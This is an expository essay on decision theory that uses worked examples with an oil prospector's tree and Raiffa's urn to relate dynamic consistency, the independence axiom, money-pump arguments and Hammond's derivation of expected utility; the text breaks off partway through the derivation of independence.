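# Dynamic consistency arguments for expected utility and their tension with Bayesian updating

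## Decision trees, plans and expected utility

An agent is dynamically consistent if, as events unfold, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Economists and philosophers have used this property to defend expected utility theory, in which an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. The economist Peter Hammond gave the most developed version of this defence, deriving expected utility from conditions on how an agent behaves in problems that unfold step by step. Yet an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities on new evidence in the standard way (Bayes' rule) will, in some problems, abandon its own best plan. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a stranger who has predicted the agent's policy asks for money after a coin toss. Promising to pay was worthwhile before the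 toss, but paying afterwards is a pure loss. Hammond's result and this inconsistency are compatible because they concern problems with different assumptions, which are easy to miss without a worked example.

### An oil prospector's tree

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in time. Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study*, adapted from Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis*, contains a convenient one. An oil prospector must decide whether to drill at a site before his option on it expires. Drilling costs $70,000. After that cost he loses $70,000 if the hole is dry, makes $50,000 if it is "wet" and makes $200,000 if it is "soaking". He can first pay $10,000 for a seismic test, which will find no underground structure (a bad sign), an open structure (middling) or a closed structure (good). His probabilities for each combination of oil and test result are these:

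| | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Wet | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| Soaking | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.240 | 1.000 |

The tree begins at a decision node, where the agent chooses whether to test. If he tests, he reaches a chance node, where something outside his control determines which of the three test results occurs, with known probabilities. Each result leads to another decision node, where he chooses whether to drill, and drilling leads to another chance node for the oil. Each path through the tree ends in a consequence. For example, the path "test, open structure, drill, soaking" ends in a gain of $190,000.

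Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, distinguishes chance nodes from event nodes. At a chance node, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, the probabilities are given. At an event node, such as a horse race, an unknown state of the world determines the branch and no probabilities are given. Strictly, the oil under the site calls for an event node, but the prospector can treat it as a chance node once he has settled on the probabilities in the table.

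A plan (also "strategy" or "policy") is a rule that specifies a choice at every decision node the agent might reach. For example, "test, then drill unless there is no structure" is a plan, but "test" alone is not because it doesn't settle whether to drill. The continuation tree at a node is that node and everything that can follow it. Once the prospector has learned that the structure is open, the only decision in his continuation tree is whether to drill, and he has already spent the $10,000.

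### Two ways to solve it

Suppose for now that the prospector cares only about his expected gain in dollars. One way to solve the tree is to list every plan at the start, calculate the expected gain of each and pick the best. Decision theorists call this the normal form. He has ten plans, two without the test and eight with it, since he can drill or not after each of three results.

| Plan | Expected gain ($ thousands) |
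|---|---|
| Test, drill if open or closed | 22.5 |
| No test, drill | 20.0 |
| Test, drill only if closed | 11.0 |
| Test, drill whatever the result | 10.0 |
| Test, drill only if open | 1.5 |
| No test, don't drill | 0.0 |
| Test, drill if closed or no structure | −1.5 |
| Test, never drill | −10.0 |
| Test, drill if open or no structure | −11.0 |
| Test, drill only if no structure | −22.5 |

The first figure is the sum of the values from the open-structure and closed-structure columns of the probability table, minus 10 for the test. Multiplying each open-structure entry by the payoff from drilling and adding the products gives 0.150 × (−70) + 0.120 × 50 + 0.080 × 200 = 11.5. The same calculation for the closed-structure column gives 21.

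The other method, the extensive form, is to settle each choice at the node where it arises, usually starting from the end of the tree. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, call this "folding back": one finds the best choice at each final decision node, replaces the node with the value of that choice, and repeats on the smaller tree that remains. At each final decision node the prospector now needs probabilities for the oil given the test result, which he gets by dividing each entry in the column for that result by the column's total.

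| Test result | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Drill ($ thousands) | Don't drill ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.732 | 0.220 | 0.049 | −40.5 | −10 |
| Open | 0.429 | 0.343 | 0.229 | 22.9 | −10 |
| Closed | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 77.5 | −10 |

He drills if the test shows an open or a closed structure, and otherwise does not drill. Folding back gives the test branch a value of 0.410 × (−10) + 0.350 × 22.9 + 0.240 × 77.5 = 22.5, compared with 20 for drilling without a test. The plan and its value are the same as before.

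The agreement is no accident of these numbers. The value of any plan that includes the test is a sum with one term for each result:

value of plan = Σ P(result) × (expected gain, given the result, from what the plan prescribes there)

The decision after an open structure affects only one term of the sum. Multiplying that term by 0.350 does not change which decision makes it largest. So an agent who picks the best action for each result separately has also picked the best plan.

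This argument assumes that the total is a plain sum, so nothing in the closed-structure term can change the value of drilling after an open one. It also assumes that the probabilities do not depend on what the agent chooses, which Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, state explicitly and call "act-state independence". This second assumption is true of oil, which was in the ground or not before the prospector made any plan, but it is questionable when someone else has predicted the plan and acted on the prediction.

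The test result must also have a probability above zero. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) gives a small tree that shows why. If event A₁ happens, the agent reaches a node with a choice between a 60% chance of 2, worth 1.2, and a sure 1. If A₁ does not happen, the agent gets a gamble worth 1.2. When A₁ has probability one half, the plan to gamble at the node is worth 1.2 and the plan to take the sure 1 is worth 1.1, so gambling is better both at the start and at the node. When A₁ has probability zero, both plans are worth 1.2, so the agent has no reason at the start to prefer either, although gambling is still better at the node. Hammond excludes zero probabilities from his trees because his conditions would otherwise require the agent to be indifferent between all consequences.

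In the same paper, Huntley and Troffaes examined a wide variety of other choice rules, including rules for agents who cannot settle on exact probabilities. They found that almost none of them makes the solution of the whole tree match the solution of its parts in every tree, as expected utility does. Arguments from consistency build on this result.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Dollars are a poor measure of what most people care about. The prospector in the Harvard case has $100,000 in all, and he is afraid of losing it. He would only just accept an even bet between losing everything and ending up with $400,000. If losing everything has utility 0 and $400,000 has utility 1, then his present $100,000 must have utility 0.5. His other answers give $200,000 a utility of 0.75 and $40,000 a utility of 0.25. A lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ then has the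 expected utility

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

or, in words, the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up. With straight lines drawn between the prospector's five points, drilling untested comes to about 0.46, the best plan with a test to just under 0.495, and walking away to 0.5. He should now leave the site alone, though a slightly different curve could reverse the narrow verdict on the test. The match between the two methods of solution survives, because the argument for it goes through with utilities in place of dollars.

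The classical argument for ranking lotteries by this sum starts from conditions on preference. A ⪰ B means that the agent likes A at least as well as B, A ~ B means that it likes them equally, and pA + (1−p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A | The agent can compare any two options. |
| Transitivity | If A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C | The ranking never runs in a circle. |
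| Continuity | If A ⪰ B ⪰ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one. |
| Independence | A ⪰ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ⪰ pB + (1−p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. |
| Sure-thing principle | (A on E, C off E) ⪰ (B on E, C off E) if and only if (A on E, D off E) ⪰ (B on E, D off E) | What two acts share when event E fails does not affect their ranking. |

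John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet the first four conditions exactly when some utility function u represents them as maximising EU. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for acts whose outcomes depend on states of unknown probability. The sure-thing principle plays the role of independence in his theorem, and together with his other axioms it ensures that the agent's preferences determine its probabilities as well as its utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out both theorems.

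Each of the conditions is open to dispute. Many philosophers doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a case against continuity in which a gamble yields either $10 or death. Many people think no chance of death is small enough to make the gamble acceptable, yet the same people cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death. But the dispute over dynamic consistency is mostly about independence, which is violated by a well-known pattern of choices called the Allais preferences.

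Independence can also be read in terms of decision trees. Suppose a chance node leads to a choice between A and B with probability p, and to C otherwise. Before the node resolves, the agent compares pA + (1−p)C with pB + (1−p)C. If the agent reaches the choice, the comparison is between A and B. Under independence, the two comparisons come out the same way.

Hammond states the sure-thing principle in a form that makes the same link for events. He gives the agent a separate ranking ⪰ᴱ for each event E, the ranking it would use if only E remained possible, and requires that (A on E, C off E) ⪰ (B on E, C off E) if and only if A ⪰ᴱ B. This is stronger than Savage's principle because it connects what the agent prefers before learning E with what it prefers afterwards, and because it rules out events that the agent treats as impossible.

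Bayes' rule concerns the probabilities themselves. For a state s and an event E with P(E) > 0,

P(s | E) = P(s and E) / P(E)

When the agent learns E, it gives probability zero to everything E excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion so that they sum to one. The prospector followed this rule when he divided each column of his table by its total, and the probability of a dry hole fell from 0.5 to 0.43 when he learned that the structure was open. This way of updating is also called "conditionalization". In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond calls an agent Bayesian rational if it assigns probabilities to uncertain events, maximises expected utility and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

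### Dynamic consistency, and two things called consequentialism

Dynamic consistency compares judgements made at different nodes. In Hammond's formal definition, the agent makes a new plan at each node for the continuation tree that starts there. The agent is dynamically consistent if these new plans are always the remaining parts of the plans it judged best ex ante (at the start of the tree, before any evidence arrived). The prospector who cares only about dollars is dynamically consistent because he planned to drill if he found an open structure, and when he finds one, he still prefers drilling, at $22,900, to stopping, at −$10,000. He would be dynamically inconsistent if he planned to drill and then preferred to stop, given the same probabilities and payoffs.

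A change of taste can produce the same failure. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 on the thirtieth day because impatience grows as a reward comes near. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he has himself tied to the mast. Such cases fall outside the arguments about expected utility and Bayes' rule, in which the agent's information can change but its valuation of outcomes stays fixed.

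Deriving expected utility from dynamic consistency requires a further premise. Two candidates for this premise are both called "consequentialism" in the literature, and neither is the moral theory of that name.

The first is Hammond's own, from *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988), which defines behaviour as consequentialist if its consequences depend only on which consequences were feasible, whatever the structure of the tree. Suppose the prospector had to choose one of the ten plans in a single move, by handing his crew a sealed instruction before the test. That tree has a different shape from the original but offers the same lotteries over money, so a consequentialist in Hammond's sense must end up with the same lottery in both.

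The second candidate is separability, which requires that choice at a node ignore branches that can no longer be reached. Once the prospector has a report of an open structure, his choice should not depend on how rich the site would have been if the structure had been closed. Many economists call this premise "consequentialism", which Gul and Lantto define as the requirement that the best choice at a final decision node be the same in every tree in which the node appears.

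A prospector whose ranking of lotteries violates independence can satisfy one premise and still violate the other. If he picks the best plan at the start and carries it out regardless, the sealed instruction and the open tree yield the same lottery, as Hammond's condition requires of the tree as a whole. But what he does after an open structure may then depend on what the closed-structure branch contained, which violates separability. If he instead looks only forward at each node, he respects separability, but the open tree may leave him with a lottery he would never have chosen by sealed instruction. An expected-utility maximiser avoids both problems in this tree.

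Hammond's derivation rules out both of these prospectors because he applies his condition at every node and treats each continuation tree as a fresh decision problem. This introduces separability. The economist Mark Machina, whom Gul and Lantto quote, objected that Hammond's premise amounts to a dynamic version of the separability that people who reject expected utility already deny.

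## How breaking independence leads an agent to abandon its plan

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries in which many people violate the independence axiom. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later writers change to dollars. The table below follows Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) but represents each lottery as 100 equally likely tickets.

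| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because L₁ pays $1M for sure and L₂ has a 1% chance of paying nothing. Many people also prefer L₄ to L₃, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5M looks better than an 11% chance of $1M. But the choice between L₁ and L₂ differs from the choice between L₃ and L₄ only in what the 89 tickets in the last column pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same in both lotteries. Under independence, those tickets cannot affect the ranking, so anyone who prefers L₁ to L₂ must also prefer L₃ to L₄.

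No utility function fits the usual pattern. For an expected-utility maximiser, preferring L₁ to L₂ means that

u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0)

Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides leaves 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0). Preferring L₄ to L₃ gives the same inequality the other way round.

Someone with these preferences can object that the axiom is too strong. Howard Raiffa answered this objection in 1968 by putting the choices into a decision tree.

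### Raiffa's urn

Lotito retells Raiffa's argument in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at 9:00 the agent draws a ball at random. If it is orange, the agent receives a prize Q. If it is white, the agent chooses at 9:05 between $1M for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 somebody asks the agent which it will choose if the ball is white.

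If Q is $1M, the plan to take the sure million gives L₁, and the plan to gamble gives L₂, because 10/11 of 11% is 10%. If Q is $0, the same two plans give L₃ and L₄. Each Allais choice is therefore a choice of plan for the same decision node, which the agent has an 11% chance of reaching in either tree.

Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what Q was, and whether the answer at 8:55 should differ from the choice at 9:05. Separability requires that the choice not depend on Q, and dynamic consistency requires that the earlier answer match the later choice. Anyone who accepts both requirements has to rank the plans as independence requires. Hammond later extended this reasoning from one urn to decision trees in general.

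An agent that has the Allais preferences and accepts separability has the same preference at the node whatever Q was. If it prefers the gamble there, it abandons its plan to take the sure million in the tree where orange pays $1M. If it prefers the sure million there, it abandons its plan to gamble in the tree where orange pays nothing. An agent that is exactly indifferent at the node has no reason to depart from either plan, but it abandons its plan in a different tree, described below.

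### One agent in the tree

Consider an agent that follows risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that permits the Allais preferences and that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as an account of rational choice. For a lottery whose outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best,

value = u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that r(p) = p², so an improvement with a 50% chance counts for a quarter of its size. Suppose also that $0, $1M and $5M have utilities 0, 1 and 2.

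| When the agent compares | Sure $1M after white | Gamble after white |
|---|---|---|
| 8:55, orange pays $1M | 1 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| 8:55, orange pays $0 | 0.11² = 0.0121 | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 |
| 9:05, after a white ball | 1 | 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 |

At 8:55 the agent has the Allais preferences, so it plans to take the gamble in the tree where orange pays nothing and the sure million in the tree where orange pays $1M. At 9:05 it prefers the gamble in both trees, so it follows its plan in the first tree but abandons it in the second.

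The agent switches because r is curved. At 8:55, the gamble lowers the chance of getting at least $1M from 1 to 0.99, which subtracts 0.0199 from its value, while its 10% chance of the larger prize adds only 0.01. At the node, the same gamble lowers the chance of at least $1M from 1 to 10/11, which subtracts 0.17, but the larger prize now adds 0.83. The agent uses the same rule for valuing lotteries at both times, but applies it to the whole tree at 8:55 and to the continuation tree at 9:05.

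### Naive and sophisticated choice

How much the switch harms the agent depends on whether the agent foresees it. The economist Robert Strotz drew this distinction in 1956 for a consumer who plans spending over time and whose tastes change with the date. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't notice that it will later want something else. Strotz's alternative was "consistent planning", in which the consumer discards every plan it would not carry out and picks the best of the rest. Hammond later called this "sophisticated choice".

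Lotito illustrates naive and sophisticated choice with a 1976 example from Hammond. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once addicted, however, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated chooser foresees that they would not stop and so never starts.

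In the tree where orange pays $1M, the naive version of the risk-weighted agent says at 8:55 that it will take the sure million. But if it draws a white ball, it gambles instead. Its choices over the whole tree therefore give it L₂, the lottery it ranked lower at the start.

A trader can also easily take money from the agent. Suppose utility is linear up to $1M, so that $10,000 is worth 0.01, and the agent's standing instruction is to gamble after a white ball. At 8:55, a trader offers to change the instruction to "take the sure million" for a $5,000 fee. The agent accepts, because the change is worth 0.0099 to it and the fee is worth only 0.005. If the ball is white, the trader offers to change the instruction back for another $5,000, and the agent accepts again. The agent ends up with the same lottery it began with, minus $5,000 if the ball was orange and $10,000 if it was white.

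The sophisticated version refuses the first trade. It knows that it would pay to reverse the instruction after a white ball, so it cannot count on following the safe plan, and the best it can expect from the tree is L₂, worth 0.9901. It is dynamically consistent in the sense that it never adopts a plan it later abandons.

### Paying to remove an option

Suppose someone offers at 8:55 to remove the gamble from the tree for a fee. If the sophisticated agent pays, it receives $1M less the fee whichever ball it draws. If it refuses, it faces L₂. With utility linear in money up to $1M, it is indifferent between L₂ and a sure $990,100, so it will pay any fee up to $9,900.

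Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the comparison. Without the offer, the sophisticated agent ends up with L₂, although some plan in the tree would have given it L₁. By its initial ranking, it has lost an opportunity, but nobody has taken its money. Nor is L₂ worse in every case, because on 10 of the 100 balls it pays $5M where L₁ pays $1M. Gustafsson gives a similar reason for denying that Raiffa's own cases are money pumps.

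The loss is harder to excuse when the agent receives the offer. If the fee is $5,000, the agent ends up with $995,000 whichever ball it draws. If it had refused the offer and stuck to a plan of taking the sure million after a white ball, it would have ended up with $1 million whichever ball it drew. In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues more generally that risk-weighted utility can lead an agent in a sequential problem to adopt a strategy when an available alternative would have turned out better in every possible state of the world.

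The agent can answer that the better plan was never available to it. At 8:55 it cannot make its 9:05 self turn down the gamble, so the fee buys something it would otherwise lack. Gustafsson accepts that paying may be rational at that point, given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent cannot rely on carrying out the better plan.

This reply seems right about the source of the problem, but the agent still has one way to avoid it. The later preference for the gamble leads the agent to abandon its plan only because, after a white ball, the agent ignores what an orange ball would have paid. A resolute chooser, one that carries out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier, would refuse the offer and keep the whole million.

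### Are sophisticated choosers immune to money pumps?

Philosophers first used money pumps against cyclic preferences, and foresight defeats the simplest version. In Gustafsson's example, a job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She starts with the full professorship, and a dean charges her $20 for each of three swaps that bring her back to it, $60 poorer. If she knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can see that the last swap would return her to the start at a loss, so she stops after the first swap, with the assistant post, which she prefers to the full professorship.

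Rabinowicz recalls that he and the philosopher Edward McClennen had both concluded from such cases that sophisticated choosers escape the pump. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a version that works on agents who look ahead. In their version, the payment comes first. Suppose the dean says he will offer the candidate the associate post and, if she declines it, the assistant post, but will make neither offer if she pays him $20 now. She would accept the assistant post if he offered it. Knowing this, she would accept the associate post when he offered that. She prefers her present contract, even at a cost of $20, to the associate post, so she pays $20 to keep the contract she already had.

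The sophisticated agent with the urn is in the same position. In an online exchange in 2026, one participant claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune because they never adopt a plan that they will later abandon. Another objected that the usual definition of a money pump does not require a broken plan. In Gustafsson's wording, the agent only has to "end up paying for something they could have kept for free" while knowing the decision problem in advance. The first participant accepted the correction and limited the claim of immunity to resolute choosers. The correction is sound on that definition, because the foresight that protects the agent from the trader who charges twice also makes the agent pay the fee at 8:55.

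### Gustafsson's money pumps for independence

In Gustafsson's general form of the argument, an agent prefers A to B but prefers pB + (1−p)C to pA + (1−p)C. It starts with pB + (1−p)C, and an exploiter offers to leave it alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the event with probability p occurs, the exploiter will offer it A in exchange for B. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay the fee amounts to choosing pA + (1−p)C. If the fee is small enough, the agent would rather pay it and keep pB + (1−p)C, so it pays. In the urn, A is the gamble, B is the sure million, C is the million for an orange ball and p is 0.11.

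This version requires a strict preference between A and B, which the Allais preferences alone do not imply. Gustafsson gives a second pump, using all four Allais lotteries, for an agent that is indifferent at the node. A fair coin decides whether the agent receives L₂ or L₃, so overall it has a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap L₂ for L₁, or L₃ for L₄, charging, say, $200. An agent with the Allais preferences would accept whichever swap it is offered.

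A coin toss between L₁ and L₄, however, also gives a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. Together, the two swaps leave the overall lottery unchanged but make the agent $200 poorer. A sophisticated agent foresees this and will pay $100 before the toss to keep the exploiter from making the offers, which leaves it with its original lottery, less $100 in every case.

The money pump assumes that if two lotteries offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, agents prefer the one that deducts less from each prize. Gustafsson points out that even a cautious agent should accept this assumption, and that Buchak herself accepts a stronger principle.

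An agent may instead prefer A to B but be indifferent between them once each is mixed with C. Gustafsson reduces this case to the first pump. He takes A⁻, a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. The agent ranks the mixture of A⁻ and C below the mixture of A and C, and therefore below the mixture of B and C. So it prefers A⁻ to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A⁻, which is the pattern the first pump exploits. This step needs transitivity and another mild assumption about dominance, and the full defence of independence also needs completeness.

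The basic pump assumes that an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. It also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would push an otherwise rational agent into a loss of this kind in some possible situation, even one it will never meet. The argument is about whether the preferences are coherent, not how often they cost money, so the second assumption can be defended against a critic who objects that few people will ever encounter a trader with an urn.

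The argument also assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices. This assumption is questionable in some trees, because an agent that reaches a node only by choosing irrationally may have little reason to trust its rationality from then on. Gustafsson designs his pumps so that the recommended choice, paying the fee, leaves no further choices to make. If refusing the fee were rational, the agent would still be rational when it reached the later node, and would accept the swap there. But refusing would then lead to a lottery that the agent likes less than what it gets by paying, so refusing is not rational.

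A defender of the Allais preferences may say that the outcomes have been described too coarsely. Getting nothing after passing up a sure million hurts more than getting nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing, and if these are different outcomes, the preferences don't violate independence. Gustafsson replies that if there is no limit on how finely outcomes may be divided, any sequence of choices will fit any requirement of rationality. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Under this rule, redescribing the outcomes doesn't automatically remove the violation, but the reply won't persuade a critic who thinks it is rational to care about disappointment.

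The argument depends most on the assumption of separability. Gustafsson defends it by comparing forgone options to sunk costs. Once an option is out of reach, its past availability should not guide the present choice. In the urn example, the payment for an orange ball should not matter after a white one is drawn. People who hold the Allais preferences on reflection may think that it does matter, and the money pump provides no independent argument against them.

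### Dropping independence or dropping ordering

A critic of expected utility could drop independence, or could instead drop completeness or transitivity, which together make preferences an ordering. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued that the two revisions have different consequences, because an agent that drops independence but keeps the ordering becomes incoherent in sequential problems. He therefore favoured giving up ordering.

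The risk-weighted agent illustrates the difficulty, which concerns options between which an agent is indifferent. After a white ball, it values the gamble at 1.65. If utility also rises linearly from $1M to $5M, it is then indifferent between the gamble and a sure payment of about $3.6M. At 8:55, in the tree where orange pays $1M, suppose the agent must choose between a sure $1M and a plan that ends in the gamble after a white ball. It chooses the sure $1M, since the plan is worth 0.9901. But if the white ball leads to $3.6M instead, the plan is worth about 1.008 and the agent chooses the plan. Replacing the gamble with an option the agent considers exactly as good at that node therefore reverses its choice at the start.

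An agent that keeps independence and drops completeness can avoid abandoning its plan. Suppose it cannot settle how much better $5M is than $1M, and so considers several utility functions plausible. Some of them rank L₁ above L₂ and L₃ above L₄, while others reverse both rankings. The agent may pick L₁ in one choice and L₄ in the other, as in the Allais pattern, without strictly preferring either. After a white ball is drawn, it still has no preference between the sure million and the gamble, so nothing leads it to change course. It is not indifferent between them either, since adding a dollar to one would not make the agent prefer it, and so it has no reason to treat one as a substitute for the other.

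Gustafsson contends that incomplete preferences are also open to money pumps. Suppose an agent cannot rank B against A, or against a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B and then B for the worse version of A. But it may also refuse the second swap, and Gustafsson grants that this pump permits the loss without forcing it. To show that the preferences are irrational, he needs further principles, including one that the rationality of the first swap cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The argument against dropping completeness therefore needs more premises than the basic pump against dropping independence, an asymmetry that still favours Seidenfeld.

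In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) defends agents that violate independence. Such an agent can avoid dynamic inconsistency by foresight, as a sophisticated chooser does, or by adjusting its later preferences to the plan it has chosen, as a resolute chooser does. Rabinowicz argues, against McClennen, Machina and others, that the two approaches can be compatible, and he calls the combination "wise choice". A wise chooser may come to prefer the sure million after a white ball because it planned to take it, but before relying on the plan, it also predicts how far its preferences will adjust. In a Swedish article from the same year, Rabinowicz allows the size of the adjustment to vary between agents.

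Wise choice gives a possible answer to Seidenfeld's charge. If preferences at a node can depend on the rest of the tree, an agent that is indifferent between the gamble and $3.6M in isolation need not be indifferent between them after drawing a white ball from this urn. The substitution would then fail. But this answer rejects the separability of preferences, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts Raiffa's first "no". It also depends on the agent's psychology, since an agent whose preferences don't adjust is a sophisticated chooser and will pay the fee.

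### What betweenness preserves

An agent that gives up independence can still keep some of its benefits for planning. Gul and Lantto study a weaker condition, betweenness, under which an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Unlike independence, betweenness does not restrict how the agent ranks the two lotteries after mixing each with a third, so it allows the Allais preferences.

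The risk-weighted agent violates even this condition. It assigns a value of 1 to both a sure $1M and a 71% chance of $5M, but only 0.85 to a coin toss between them. Suppose it can either take the sure $1M now or toss a coin. If the coin lands tails, it gets the 71% gamble, and if it lands heads, it chooses between that gamble and the sure $1M. At the start, taking the $1M is as good as any plan. But if the agent tosses the coin and gets heads, it should avoid the $1M according to its original ranking, because taking the $1M on heads and the gamble on tails is the mixture it valued at only 0.85.

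Gul and Lantto prove that betweenness removes this kind of problem. They consider agents who always choose a plan whose resulting lottery ranks highest in a continuous ranking, and who prefer lotteries that give better prizes with higher probability. For these agents, betweenness is equivalent to each of three other conditions.

- **Weak consequentialism.** Suppose a lottery was among the best at the start and is still available at a later node, where the agent has no options that it lacked at the start. Then choosing that lottery is still acceptable. Gul and Lantto's reasoning is that the agent has no cause for disappointment, since the best lottery is still there, and none for elation, since it has gained no new options.
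- **Solvability by dynamic programming.** The agent can combine best choices from different nodes. In their example, a commuter judges two plans equally good and better than any other: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving in rain and walking in sunshine must then be just as good.
- **Expected utility within each tree.** For any given tree, the agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function, but the function may differ from tree to tree.

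These conditions do not solve the agent's problem at Raiffa's urn. Weak consequentialism applies only if every option at the later node was also available at the start. The sure million was available at 8:55, but the 10/11 chance of $5M was not, because the agent could reach it only after a white ball. So an agent can satisfy betweenness, have the Allais preferences and still have to choose between breaking its plan and letting the orange balls affect its choice. Gul and Lantto assume from the outset that the agent follows its ranking of complete plans, so their agents let the orange balls affect their choices.

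Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, consider an agent who satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability in a particular decision tree and uses the same kind of theory throughout. In their example, a firm decides what to produce, learns its unit cost and then chooses a marketing plan before it knows the size of the market. Under these conditions, a firm that satisfies betweenness can depart from expected utility when it evaluates the uncertainty about cost or the uncertainty about the market, but not both. The same limit applies to rank-dependent theories, which include risk-weighted utility.

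## Hammond's derivation of expected utility from behaviour in decision trees

Raiffa's urn shows what happens to an agent with the Allais preferences in one particular tree. In 1988 Hammond extended the reasoning to every finite decision tree and dropped the assumption that the agent has a preference ordering. He starts from a behaviour rule, which picks out one or more acceptable moves at each decision node of each tree. He puts three conditions on the rule and proves that an agent whose rule meets them behaves as if it had a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries that satisfies independence.

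### The premises

Hammond (1992) states the conditions simply in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*. "Unrestricted domain" requires the rule to cover every finite tree that can be built from the given consequences, including purely hypothetical trees. Hammond argues that a theory of good decisions is incomplete if it covers only some of these trees. The condition also lets him construct whatever tree he needs in the proofs.

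Under "consistency in continuation trees", the acceptable moves at a node are the same whether the node is part of a larger tree or the tree starts there. For example, whether the agent may choose $1M or the gamble after drawing a white ball from Raiffa's urn doesn't change if it is offered the same choice without drawing a ball first.

The remaining condition is consequentialism in Hammond's sense. A tree's feasible set consists of the lotteries that the agent could get by following some plan in the tree. If two trees have the same feasible set, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both.

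When Hammond restated the theorem in 2022, he illustrated the idea with a story of Leonard Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling. But he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. He can get the car alone or the car with the radio at the same prices whether he orders everything at once or buys the car first. If he gets the radio in one case and not in the other, splitting the decision into stages has changed what he ends up with. Savage thought the man would see this as an error.

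The 2022 version starts from the agent's choices between pairs of lotteries, with a separate ranking for each event that might be known to have occurred. Hammond calls this family of rankings "prerational" if some choice function agrees with the rankings and some behaviour rule, defined on every finite tree, follows that choice function. At every node, the rule must lead to exactly the results that the choice function selects from those still feasible. He describes such behaviour as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences, by which he means consequences of mistakes the agent could have foreseen, as the car buyer could, and not bad luck or the feeling of regret. He proves that a family of rankings is prerational if and only if each ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the family satisfies his strong form of the sure-thing principle.

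### Deriving independence

Take any lotteries L, M and N and any probability a greater than 0 and less than 1. Build a tree that begins with a chance node. With probability a it leads to a decision node where the agent chooses between L and M, and otherwise it leads to N. The agent has two plans, so the feasible sets are

from the start: {aL + (1−a)N, aM + (1−a)N}

at the decision node: {L, M}

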